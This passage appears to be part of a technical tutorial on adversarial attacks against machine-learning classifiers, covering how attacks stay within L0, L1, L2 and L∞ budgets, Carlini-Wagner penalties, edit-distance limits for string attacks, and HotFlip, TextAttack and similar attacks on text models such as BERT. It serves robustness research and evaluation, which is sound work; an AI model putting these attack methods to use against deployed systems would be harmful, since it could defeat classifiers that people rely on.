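Some attacks meet the budget without a true projection. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a classifier that detects tumour cells in tissue images and met their L1 limit by rescaling. In the example above, rescaling gives $(0.3, -0.15, 0.05)$, which is within budget but further from the proposal and no longer sparse. For L0, they updated only the pixels with the largest gradients. This respects the limit if the attacker picks the pixels once, but if the chosen pixels change between steps, the total number altered can exceed it. Their attacks flipped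 the label every time, even under strict limits, so a rough method was enough against that undefended classifier.

### Why the order of operations matters

The box constraint requires each $\delta_i$ to lie between $-x_i$ and $1 - x_i$. The L∞ limit also applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can find the nearest point in $S$ by clipping to the two limits in either order.

The order does matter under L1. Suppose the original input is $(0.95, 0.5)$, the budget is 0.5 and the loss is linear with gradient $(3, 1)$. A step of 0.2 times the gradient would change the input by $(0.6, 0.2)$, which has an L1 norm of 0.8.

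Projecting onto the L1 ball (all perturbations within the L1 budget) subtracts 0.15 from each entry and gives $(0.45, 0.05)$. But the first number can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches 1, so clipping to the box leaves $(0.05, 0.05)$. The clipping discards 0.4 of the 0.5 budget, all of it from the first number's share.

Projecting onto both sets together gives $(0.05, 0.2)$. This change has an L1 norm of 0.25, still well within the limit, and raises the loss by 0.35 instead of 0.20.

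More steps make the difference larger:

| After step | Project, then clip | Project onto both together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.40) |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.45) |
| Rise in loss | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first attack makes no further progress, while the second reaches the best possible perturbation. With steps a quarter as long, the first attack does better but still misses the best perturbation, settling at $(0.05, 0.35)$ for a rise of 0.50.

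Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derived the joint projections for L0, L1 and L2. For L1 the formula is

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sign}(a_i)\max(|a_i| - \lambda, 0)\big)$$

where "clip" moves a value into the range from $-x_i$ to $1 - x_i$. This also subtracts first and clips second. What differs is the choice of $\lambda$, which now makes the total *after clipping* equal to the budget, or is zero if the clipped proposal already fits. In the example it is zero. A computer can find $\lambda$ by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the range that must contain it.

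The L2 version divides every entry by $1 + \lambda$ and then clips, with $\lambda$ again chosen to suit the result after clipping.

Swapping the two operations works in the example because the clipped change is already within budget, but it doesn't work in general. With a budget of 0.15, clipping first gives $(0.05, 0.2)$, and the L1 projection then cuts this to $(0, 0.15)$. The allowed point nearest to the original change is $(0.05, 0.10)$, which preserves the change to the number with the steeper gradient.

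### "Mind the Box"

Two earlier L1 versions of PGD, one by Tramèr and Boneh and one by Maini and colleagues, projected first and then clipped. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that the result stays within the allowed set but never uses more of the L1 budget than the joint projection does, and usually uses less. The attack therefore in effect searches only part of the allowed set. They also showed that the joint projection takes essentially no longer to compute than the plain L1 projection.

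The problem is worst when a step changes few numbers. In simulations where each step changed fewer than about 50 numbers, projecting and then clipping gave a result deep inside the L1 ball, while the joint projection stayed on the ball's surface. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack changes 31 numbers per step on CIFAR-10.

The box also spreads the best L1 step over several numbers, because the attacker has to switch to another number whenever one reaches the end of its range. On a random image, a number can change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should change about 24 numbers. The exact average is 24.7.

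Croce and Hein built a new attack, L1-APGD, around the joint projection. Its first steps change a fifth of the input's numbers, and later steps change fewer, depending on how sparse the best perturbation so far is. The stronger version takes the first 30% of its steps within three times the norm limit, the next 30% within twice the limit, and the rest within the limit itself. Each time the limit shrinks, the attack projects the perturbation back inside it.

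They tested L1-APGD on 12 CIFAR-10 models with an L1 budget of 12. With 100 steps, SLIDE reduced one L2-trained model's robust accuracy to 32.3%, while L1-APGD reduced it to 27.1%. For an L∞-trained model, the figures were 19.7% and 13.1%. L1-APGD was the strongest attack on every model except one with misleading gradients, where it reduced accuracy to 41.4% and a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 20.2%.

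Several published robustness figures were too high. The robustness of the two models by Maini and colleagues fell from a reported 54.0% and 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5% under a set of attacks that included L1-APGD. For two other defences, it fell from 59.6% to 7.6% and from 81.2% to 15.1%, though Croce and Hein had to retrain the second defence themselves.

The projection accounts for only part of these drops, since the new attacks also chose their steps differently and included random search. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection, the joint projection helped in almost every case, but only slightly for the two older attacks.

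L1-APGD also improved adversarial training. Earlier models trained on L1 attacks resisted little besides the attack used in training, and Maini and colleagues got less than 8% robust accuracy that way. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD gave 60.3%, while the next best model in the comparison reached 51.9%. The best L1 result among the defences in *Adversarial Frontiers*, which did not include the L1-APGD model, was 51.7%. Croce and Hein had no firm explanation for the earlier failures, but they suspected that the older attacks always changed about the same number of pixels, so the model was never trained on the other changes the limit allowed.

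Later work has kept the joint projection. Scionis and colleagues adapted L1-APGD to search for the smallest successful change. Their version lowers the L1 limit after each success and raises it after each failure, projecting onto the current L1 ball and the box together. They also wrote a procedure that divides a fixed amount of computation among several attacks. For L1, it gave the adapted attack three quarters of the largest computation allowance.

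### L0 attacks

For L0 with the box, the joint projection again has a simple form, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, used to build an L0 version of PGD called PGD0. It first clips every pixel to its valid range. For each pixel it then calculates how much closer to the proposal the result gets if that pixel changes:

$$\phi_i = a_i^2 - (a_i - \mathrm{clip}(a_i))^2$$

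The method keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ and restores the others to their original values. For colour images, $\phi_i$ is a sum over the three colour channels, and a pixel counts as changed if any channel changes. The method can also cap the change to each pixel by clipping to a narrower range.

An exact projection is less useful under L0 than under L1. In the earlier example, the original is $(0.95, 0.5)$ and the proposal is $(0.6, 0.2)$. The first entry has $\phi = 0.0575$ and the second has $\phi = 0.04$, so with a budget of one entry, the projection keeps the first and gives $(0.05, 0)$. Further steps lead back to the same point, which raises the loss by 0.15. The best choice is to change only the second number, by 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.50. To get there by small steps, the attack would have to pass through points that change both numbers, which would exceed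 the budget. The L0 set is not convex, so a straight line between two allowed points can leave it.

Newer attacks suggest that PGD0 missed many errors. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tested a model trained against PGD0, with an L0 budget of 20. The model kept 56.0% accuracy under PGD0, but only 9.9% under a variant of the new attack that projects the gradient and 21.6% under one that doesn't. Random search cut accuracy to 2.9%, which suggests that even the improved gradient attacks missed many errors.

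Random starting points are useful under L∞ but poorly suited to L0. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and found that a random start immediately used up most of the L0 budget.

AutoAttack has no L0 version. For this norm, Scionis and colleagues rely mainly on an attack called σ-zero, which their procedure gave about 70% of the largest allowance.

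### A penalty on distance

Instead of forcing the perturbation back within a budget, an attacker can make distance costly. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the idea into a much stronger attack. For a chosen wrong label $t$, they minimise

$$D(x, x + \delta) + c \cdot h(x + \delta)$$

where $h$ is zero or less exactly when the model outputs $t$. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with distance. The best $h$ they found uses the model's raw scores $Z$, before it converts them to probabilities:

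$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose the input is a single number, the distance is $\delta^2$, and the model gives the wrong label once $\delta$ reaches 0.3, so that $h$ is $0.3 - \delta$ below 0.3 and zero from there on. The minimum lies at $\delta = c/2$, or at 0.3 if $c$ is above 0.6. The attack therefore fails with $c = 0.4$, where it stops at 0.2, and succeeds at 0.3 when $c$ is 0.6 or more. The formula contains no budget, so it cannot enforce a limit such as 0.25.

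In practice a large $c$ also worsens the result, because the first steps mostly move the input towards the wrong label and do little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

The best choice of $h$ gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. The usual training loss did badly because its gradient grew from about a millionth near the original image to about a half near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ worked along the whole path between them.

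L∞ and L0 need extra work. A penalty on the L∞ norm acts only on the largest entry, so the attack shrinks that entry while another grows, and then the reverse happens. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold. They lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the entries fall below it, and stop when some entries can't be brought below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least, permanently restore its original value, and repeat until the attack fails.

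Carlini and Wagner's attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They also broke defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. However, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how large the change was. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, with the hardest target label for each image, the average L2 distance was 0.51, so the 100% success rate includes changes larger than the customary limit of 0.5.

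### A change of variables for the box

A penalty on distance does not keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step keeps them in range, but it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Another option is to clip the image only when passing it to the model, but a pixel can then drift far beyond 1, where the gradient is zero and so cannot move it back into range.

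Carlini and Wagner's alternative is to search over a new variable $w$, with

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid pixel and any standard optimiser can run without interruption. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to $w = 0$, and raising $w$ by 1 takes the pixel to 0.88. A pixel of 0.95 corresponds to $w = 1.47$, and the same increase takes it only to 0.993.

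The drawback is that pixels near black or white barely change as $w$ changes. A pixel's rate of change with $w$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$, which is 0.5 in the middle of the range but 0.002 at 0.999. An exactly black or white pixel would need an infinite $w$, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly.

With their best $h$, the choice made little difference. On MNIST, with random target labels, the average L2 distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. Sheatsley and colleagues found a clearer effect under L∞, where their attacks on MNIST did visibly worse with the change of variables than without it. This may be because near-black and near-white pixels, which make up almost all of MNIST, respond slowly under the change of variables.

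### Which methods guarantee the budget

Before any rounding to whole pixel values, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Norm budget | Box constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projection | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Project onto the norm ball, then clip | Guaranteed, but may leave budget unused | Guaranteed |
| Penalty on distance | Only discourages large changes | No effect |
| Change of variables with tanh | No effect | Guaranteed |

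Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack combines the last two, so its images are always valid but may exceed the norm limit. To use it in a test with a fixed limit, the researcher measures each perturbation afterwards and counts any over the limit as a failed attack. Such a failure is weak evidence of robustness, because there may be a misclassified image closer to the original that the attack didn't find.

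A change of variables can also guarantee an L∞ budget if tanh is scaled so that its output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original pixel and between 0 and 1. This works because L∞ limits each number separately. Restricting each number to its own range can't enforce an L1, L2 or L0 budget, which all the numbers share, or a rule that links several features.

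## Edit distance and how attacks on strings stay within it

Characters can't be clipped or rescaled like numbers, so the limit for strings is usually a number of edits. The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of permitted edits that turns one into the other. The *Levenshtein distance* is the edit distance when the permitted edits are insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters, and each counts as one.

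The Levenshtein distance between "lfjx" and "fjzx" is 2, since deleting the "l" and inserting a "z" before the "x" turns the first string into the second. Comparing the strings position by position gives three differences, because only the final "x" is in the same place in both.

The usual method of finding the distance is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds on the answers. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $s$ and the first $j$ characters of string $t$. Turning $i$ characters into nothing takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ characters from nothing takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$. Every other value is

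$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{delete } s_i \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert } t_j \\ D(i-1,j-1) + \mathbf{1}[s_i \ne t_j] & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

For the two example strings, this gives the following table:

| | (empty) | f | j | z | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **l** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **f** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **j** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
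| **x** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "j" and column "z" compares "lfj" with "fjz". The cell above gives 3 + 1, the cell to the left gives 1 + 1, and the diagonal cell gives 2 + 1, so this cell holds the minimum, 2. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the full strings. Tracing back from it through the neighbour that supplied each minimum recovers the edits.

### Swapped letters

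Typists often swap two neighbouring letters, as in "lfxj" for "lfjx". Levenshtein distance counts this as two edits, for example two substitutions. Damerau–Levenshtein distance also allows swaps of adjacent letters and counts each as one edit.

How a distance counts swaps matters when comparing budgets. The attack that cut BERT's accuracy on sentiment classification to 64.1% made one swap per sentence, which is a budget of one if a swap counts as a single edit and two under Levenshtein distance.

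Some software uses a simplified version of the swap-counting distance that doesn't allow the same stretch of text to be edited twice. Under this version, the distances from "ca" to "ac" and from "ac" to "abc" are both 1, but the distance from "ca" to "abc" is 3, because the rule forbids swapping two letters and then inserting another between them. An attacker who makes two permitted edits, one after the other, can therefore produce a string at distance 3 from the original.

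### Bytes, characters, tokens and words

The count also depends on the unit. Replacing "e" with "é" is one character edit. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, "e" takes one byte and "é" normally takes two, so the same change is two byte edits. ("é" also has a second valid encoding, which takes three bytes.)

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed list. A misspelling can split one token into several. If a model has a token for "mood" but none for "mooP", it may process the altered word as "moo" and "P", so one character edit becomes two token edits.

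Word substitutions usually change few words but many characters. In *The importance of constraints*, a tutorial for TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking text models, an attack changes "Turner" to "Knapp" and "Mogul" to "Titan" in a news item about a pension dispute. The classifier's prediction changes from "Business" with 75% confidence to "Sci/tech" with 61%. The attack replaces only two words, but the Levenshtein distance is 11 characters, so it would meet a tight word limit and exceed a tight character limit.

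An absolute budget also allows a proportionally larger change to a short string than to a long one. Three edits can replace most of a four-letter domain name but amount to only a few typos in a news item. A percentage budget, such as the 10% of characters in HotFlip, scales with the string's length.

### When the distance depends on direction

Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions because every edit can be undone by another. A deletion reverses an insertion, and a second substitution reverses the first. If the rules permit an edit but not its reverse, the distance becomes asymmetric. An attacker who can only add characters, such as dots between the letters of an insult, can turn "lfj" into "lfjx" with one edit but can't turn "lfjx" back into "lfj".

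HotFlip's ban on creating vocabulary words has the same effect. Its rules allow changing "mood" to "mooP", but not "mooP" to "mood". The distance that matters for an attack is the one from the original to the altered string.

Unequal weights can also make edit distance asymmetric. *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) describes a weighted edit distance in which every insertion, deletion and substitution has its own weight, since some typing errors are more likely than others. If inserting a letter has a weight of 1 and deleting it has a weight of 3, the distance depends on which string comes first.

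Weights can also make a running total misleading. Suppose changing "a" to "b" has a weight of 5, while changing "a" to "c" and "c" to "b" each have a weight of 1. The standard definition aligns the two strings and adds the weight of the direct change for each pair of characters, so the distance from "a" to "b" is 5. An attacker who goes through "c" has a running total of only 2. This can't happen if the weights satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that no series of changes has a lower total weight than the direct change.

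### How many strings are within reach

Domain names in the earlier examples use 36 characters, the letters and digits. An attacker can replace any of the 4 letters in "lfjx" with any of 35 other characters, which gives 140 strings. Deleting one letter gives 4 more. An attacker can also insert any of the 36 characters in any of 5 places. That makes 180 insertions but only 176 different strings, because inserting a copy of a letter just before or just after it gives the same result. For example, adding an "l" on either side of the existing "l" gives "llfjx". In total, 320 strings are one edit away from "lfjx".

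For a string of $n$ characters over an alphabet of $a$, the number is

$$\underbrace{n(a-1)}_{\text{substitutions}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{deletions}} + \underbrace{n(a-1) + a}_{\text{insertions}}$$

where $r$ is the number of runs of identical characters. Runs matter because deleting either "o" from "mood" gives the same result.

With two edits, the attacker can reach 46,382 strings besides the original:

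| Length of the new string | Strings within two edits of "lfjx" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 314 |
| 4 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 19,776 |
| 6 | 18,586 |

With three edits, insertions alone give 1,526,596 strings. The number of different strings that $k$ insertions can produce depends only on the length and the alphabet:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n+k}{i} (a-1)^i$$

An attacker with a budget of one edit could try all 320 names. With larger budgets, trying every option quickly becomes impractical even for short strings, and it is much harder for longer texts. A message of 200 characters over the same alphabet has about 14,000 neighbours at one edit and about a hundred million within two. If the attacker can edit 10% of the characters, or 20 edits, there are around $10^{58}$ possibilities using substitutions alone.

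Defenders face this problem too. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that an earlier method of proving robustness has to run the model once for every possible single replacement, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for one long text.

### The cost of computing the distance

The table for two strings of 10,000 characters has about 100 million cells, and doubling the lengths quadruples the work. To test whether the distance is at most 20, however, a program needs only the cells within 20 steps of the diagonal, or about 410,000 of them. This is because $D(i,j)$ is never less than the difference between $i$ and $j$, since at least that many insertions or deletions are needed. Gorbachev cites an even faster method, the Landau–Vishkin algorithm, whose running time grows as $N + k^2$ for strings of total length $N$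 at distance $k$.

For large distances, nobody has found an exact method whose time grows as $N^{1.9}$, or as any other fixed power below 2. *Location-Aware Matching Statistics* (2026) notes that improvements so far amount to polylogarithmic factors (powers of a logarithm). In 2015 Backurs and Indyk proved that a substantially faster method would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis, an assumption then widely used in such proofs.

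SETH is about how long it takes to find true or false values for $N$ variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Trying every assignment takes about $2^N$ steps. According to SETH, no running time with a smaller constant in the exponent, such as $2^{0.99N}$, is enough for every fixed clause length.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out how formulas lead to strings:

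1. Split the variables into two halves and list the roughly $2^{N/2}$ assignments for each.
2. Turn each half-assignment into a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every clause it fails to satisfy by itself.
3. Look for one list from each half that never have a 1 in the same place. Together, these two half-assignments satisfy the whole formula. Finding such a pair is the *orthogonal vectors* problem.
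4. Encode all the lists in two long strings, whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists.

The strings are roughly $2^{N/2}$ characters long, so a method that computes edit distance in time $n^{1.9}$ for strings of length $n$ would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH with algorithms far faster than $2^{0.95N}$ for clauses of any fixed length, so the first half of the argument no longer supports anything. The second half still holds, because a fast method for edit distance would give a fast method for orthogonal vectors, which nobody has. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says the failure of these hypotheses "doesn't mean their implications are false". *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the new algorithms are not known to speed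 up orthogonal vectors, and Gorbachev writes that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis "still stands".

As of November 2026, the quadratic lower bound still stands, but it now rests on a hypothesis with less support. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another conjecture that had supported the hardness of one version of orthogonal vectors. Zhou derives the quadratic bound from an unproved replacement for SETH, but only for deterministic algorithms.

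Gorbachev reports that OpenAI published a randomised algorithm in October 2026 that approximates edit distance to within any chosen percentage in almost linear time. This matters little to an attacker limited to a few edits, who can check the exact distance quickly anyway.

### Changed positions and the L0 norm

If the attacker may only substitute characters, a limit on the number of edited positions is an L0 limit. This follows from writing each character as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the letter. A substitution moves the 1, which changes two entries but only one position in the string. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to say whether it counts entries or positions, just as they would have to say whether an L0 limit on a colour image counts numbers or pixels.

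Abad Rocamora and colleagues write the substitution-only distance between two strings of length $m$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|s_i - s'_i\|_\infty$$

where $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the one-hot vectors at position $i$. Each term is 1 if the characters differ and 0 if they match.

For strings of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never more than the number of positions at which they differ, and it can be much less. Inserting a letter at the start of a 200-character message and deleting the last letter takes two edits but can change all 200 positions. An L0 limit of two would then exclude the edited message, although a person could read it easily.

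Ebrahimi and colleagues describe $r$ steps of HotFlip as staying within an L0 distance of $r$, which is true when every step is a substitution. Their attack stores each word in a fixed-length row with padding at the end, and treats an insertion as a substitution followed by more substitutions as the remaining letters shift right. Turning "mood" into "mxood" takes one insertion but changes three positions in the row. With insertions, $r$ edits can exceed an L0 distance of $r$, although the Levenshtein distance is still at most $r$.

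The *ERP distance* (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004, connects the two kinds of limit more fully. It compares sequences of vectors $A = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$ and $B = (b_1, b_2, \dots)$, which may have different lengths. If either sequence is empty, the distance is the sum of the norms of the vectors in the other. Otherwise,

$$d(A,B) = \min \begin{cases} \|a_1\|_p + d(A_{2:},\,B) & \text{delete } a_1 \\ \|b_1\|_p + d(A,\,B_{2:}) & \text{insert } b_1 \\ \|a_1 - b_1\|_p + d(A_{2:},\,B_{2:}) & \text{change } a_1 \text{ into } b_1 \end{cases}$$

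where $A_{2:}$ is the sequence without its first vector. This is the Levenshtein calculation with the fixed cost of 1 replaced by the size of the change. For the number sequences (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5), the cheapest route deletes 0.2, keeps 0.9 and raises 0.4 to 0.5, for a distance of 0.3.

With one-hot vectors and $p = \infty$, each insertion, deletion or substitution adds 1 to the distance, so the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance. With $p = 1$, a substitution adds 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion. Inserting or deleting a vector of zeros adds nothing, so padding a sequence with zeros doesn't change its distance from any other sequence.

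A neural network turns a string into sequences of real-valued vectors, and Levenshtein distance does not apply to these. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use edit distance with real penalty (ERP) to track how far an edit can move the sequences, and they base their proofs of robustness on this.

### Keeping an attack within the limit

PGD can overshoot its limit and then project back, but attacks on strings usually stay within their limit throughout, because they make one edit at a time and can stop before exceeding it.

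One way to keep an attack within an edit-distance limit is to measure each candidate text and reject those over the limit. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe an attack as a search for a text that fools the model and passes a set of yes-or-no tests. One test is maximum edit distance, which they consider useful when the attacker is willing to misspell words. Others cover meaning, grammar and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In TextAttack, each test is a function that returns "True" or "False", and the search continues only from texts that pass.

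Another method is to count edits. Levenshtein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so a string made with at most $k$ single edits is at a distance of at most $k$. This needs no table, but the count can exceed the distance:

| Edits made to "lfjx" | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "q", then delete it | 2 | 0 |
| Change "x" to "q", then "q" to "z" | 2 | 1 |
| Change "l" to "f", "f" to "j" and "j" to "z" | 3 | 2 |

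Counting edits keeps an attack within the limit but can stop it too early. With a budget of one edit, an attacker who counts has none left after changing "lfjx" to "lfjq". An attacker who measures the distance can still replace the "q" with a "z", because "lfjz" is one edit from the original. Every string within the limit can be reached without wasting edits, but a search that takes the most promising edit at each step may not find such a route.

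Counting steps keeps an attack within an edit-distance limit only if each step is a single permitted edit. A swap of neighbouring letters can take two Levenshtein edits, so a program that counts each swap as one step can reach a distance of $2k$ in $k$ steps.

An attacker can also restrict which edits the search tries. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Belinkov and Bisk, that replaces a letter only with one next to it on the keyboard. Such rules shrink the set of possible texts and can make the changes look more like ordinary typos. They don't limit the number of edits, so the attack still needs a count or a distance check.

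An attack's reported success rate depends on how strictly it tests its changes. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, had a higher published success rate than an earlier genetic algorithm, but it also accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules, the genetic algorithm did better. After they tightened TextFooler's tests for meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Different edit budgets can distort a comparison in the same way, although Morris and colleagues' tests did not involve edit distance.

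### Comparing with the original or the previous candidate

TextAttack has a built-in test for Levenshtein distance. Its `max_edit_distance` setting is the largest distance allowed. The program measures that distance from the original text if `compare_against_original` is `True` (the default), and from the previous candidate if it is `False`.

With a budget of one and the setting at "False", an attack could proceed like this:

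| Step | Candidate | Distance from previous | Distance from "lfjx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lfjz | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | lfqz | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | laqz | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | baqz | 1 | 4 |

Every candidate passes, although by the fourth step nothing of the original is left. With the default setting, the test would reject the second candidate. In general, $t$ steps with a budget of $k$ can reach a distance of $tk$ from the original. The equivalent mistake in PGD would be to project onto a ball around the latest image instead of the original one, which would let the distance from the original grow with the number of steps.

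Measuring from the previous candidate makes sense for some rules. The TextAttack tutorial uses that setting for a rule that only lets the attack replace one name with another. If each step replaces a name with a name, so does the whole sequence. TextAttack offers the same choice for its limit on the number or percentage of changed words, but measuring from the previous candidate there would let changes accumulate, as with edit distance.

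### Separate limits for each type of edit

A single edit distance can't express separate limits on each type of edit. An attacker may be able to add text freely but not remove any, for example, or a defender may want to allow one deletion and three substitutions. In *Constrained String Editing*, Oommen (1986) showed how to find the lowest-weight sequence of edits that turns one string into another under such limits. The method applies directly to attacks, though the paper is not about them.

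The ordinary table has two dimensions, one for each string. Oommen's has three. The entry $W(i,e,s)$ is the lowest cost of using exactly $i$ insertions, $e$ deletions and $s$ substitutions, where keeping a letter counts as a substitution that costs nothing. These edits use up the first $e+s$ letters of one string and produce the first $i+s$ letters of the other. The last edit must be one of the three types, so

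$$W(i,e,s) = \min \begin{cases} W(i-1,e,s) + \text{cost of the insertion} \\ W(i,e-1,s) + \text{cost of the deletion} \\ W(i,e,s-1) + \text{cost of the substitution} \end{cases}$$

Turning a string of length $N$ into one of length $M$ with $i$ insertions requires $N - M + i$ deletions, with $M - i$ letters kept or substituted. Any set of limits on these edits can therefore be written as a list of allowed values of $i$, and the edit distance under those limits is the smallest distance among the allowed values.

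For "lfjx" and "fjzx", with each real edit costing 1, the first three possibilities are:

| Insertions | Deletions | Letters kept or substituted | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Without insertions the distance is 3, and with one insertion allowed it drops to 2.

Oommen counts kept letters as substitutions, so a limit of "at most one substitution" in his sense would rule out nearly every small change to a long text. An attacker would want to limit only real substitutions, those that change a letter. With unit costs, their number is the lowest cost minus the insertions and deletions, which gives 3, 0 and 0 for the rows above. The strings are therefore within a limit of one insertion, one deletion and no real substitutions, but outside a limit of two real substitutions with no insertions or deletions.

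Filling the whole table takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths multiplied by the shorter length, or about $10^{12}$ steps for two texts of 10,000 characters. Oommen conjectured that no method could do better in general. Small limits again greatly reduce the work, because a program that allows at most three insertions and three deletions needs only 16 combinations of the two counts for each value of $s$.

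### HotFlip and later attacks

HotFlip uses the gradient to decide which edits to try. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at position $i$ changes the one-hot vector by −1 at the entry for $a$ and +1 at the entry for $b$. If the loss were linear, it would rise by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

so a single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible substitution at once. For insertions and deletions, HotFlip adds up the terms for all the letters that shift. These sums involve more changes, so it divides each by the L2 length of the change to make the types of edit comparable.

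The estimate is rough, because replacing one letter with another is never a small step. HotFlip partly makes up for this with a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts after each edit and calculates a new gradient for each. The search stops when it has used up its 10% budget.

On news items, HotFlip needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average to make the classifier give a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required 90% confidence, it still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. About 80% of its edits were substitutions, and it deleted characters twice as often as it inserted them.

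Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained classifiers on different kinds of altered text and attacked them again, this time allowing only substitutions:

| Altered text used in training | Error on unaltered items | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Norm-limited noise added to the vectors that represent characters | 8.03% | 87.43% |
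| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real edits protected the classifier better than training on noise within a norm limit, much as training on real altered domain names worked better than training on altered feature vectors. However, the attack still succeeded on 69% of items. To save time, the training attack chose all its substitutions from one gradient, so the classifier was never trained on attacks as strong as the beam search used to test it.

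HotFlip can also replace whole words, but it rarely succeeds under strict rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar vector (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech as the original, and they barred changes to common function words. With one or two replacements, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

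An attacker who can't see the model's parameters can't compute its gradients. DeepWordBug, which Gao and others introduced in 2018, instead queries the model to find the words that most affect its output, then misspells them. Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, also queries the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list both among the attacks that limit Levenshtein distance.

Without gradients, an attacker must run the model on each candidate, so choosing the positions first reduces the number of runs. Trying every substitution in the 200-character message takes 7,000 runs, while trying them at only ten chosen positions takes 350. This narrower search may miss an edit elsewhere that would have worked.

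## When one input has several valid representations

A photograph, record or sentence can often have several representations, so the distance between two inputs depends on the representation used.

### Pixel scales

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, and for many models they then subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. For ImageNet photographs, the usual standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Changing a red value by 8 on the file's scale therefore changes it by 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and by 0.137 on the model's scale.

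If someone applies a limit of 0.031 to the model's scale instead of the 0-to-1 scale, the largest allowed change is only 0.0072 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is less than two of the file's steps rather than the intended eight, so the model would look far more robust than it does under the intended limit.

Dividing each colour by a different number also changes the shape of the allowed set. An L∞ limit of 8/255 becomes three slightly different limits: 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue. The differences are tiny for photographs but can be huge for other data. If a loan application lists age in years and income in euros, L2 treats a change of one year the same as a change of one euro. If the bank records income in thousands of euros instead, one year counts as much as a change of a thousand euros.

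### Rounding images to whole steps

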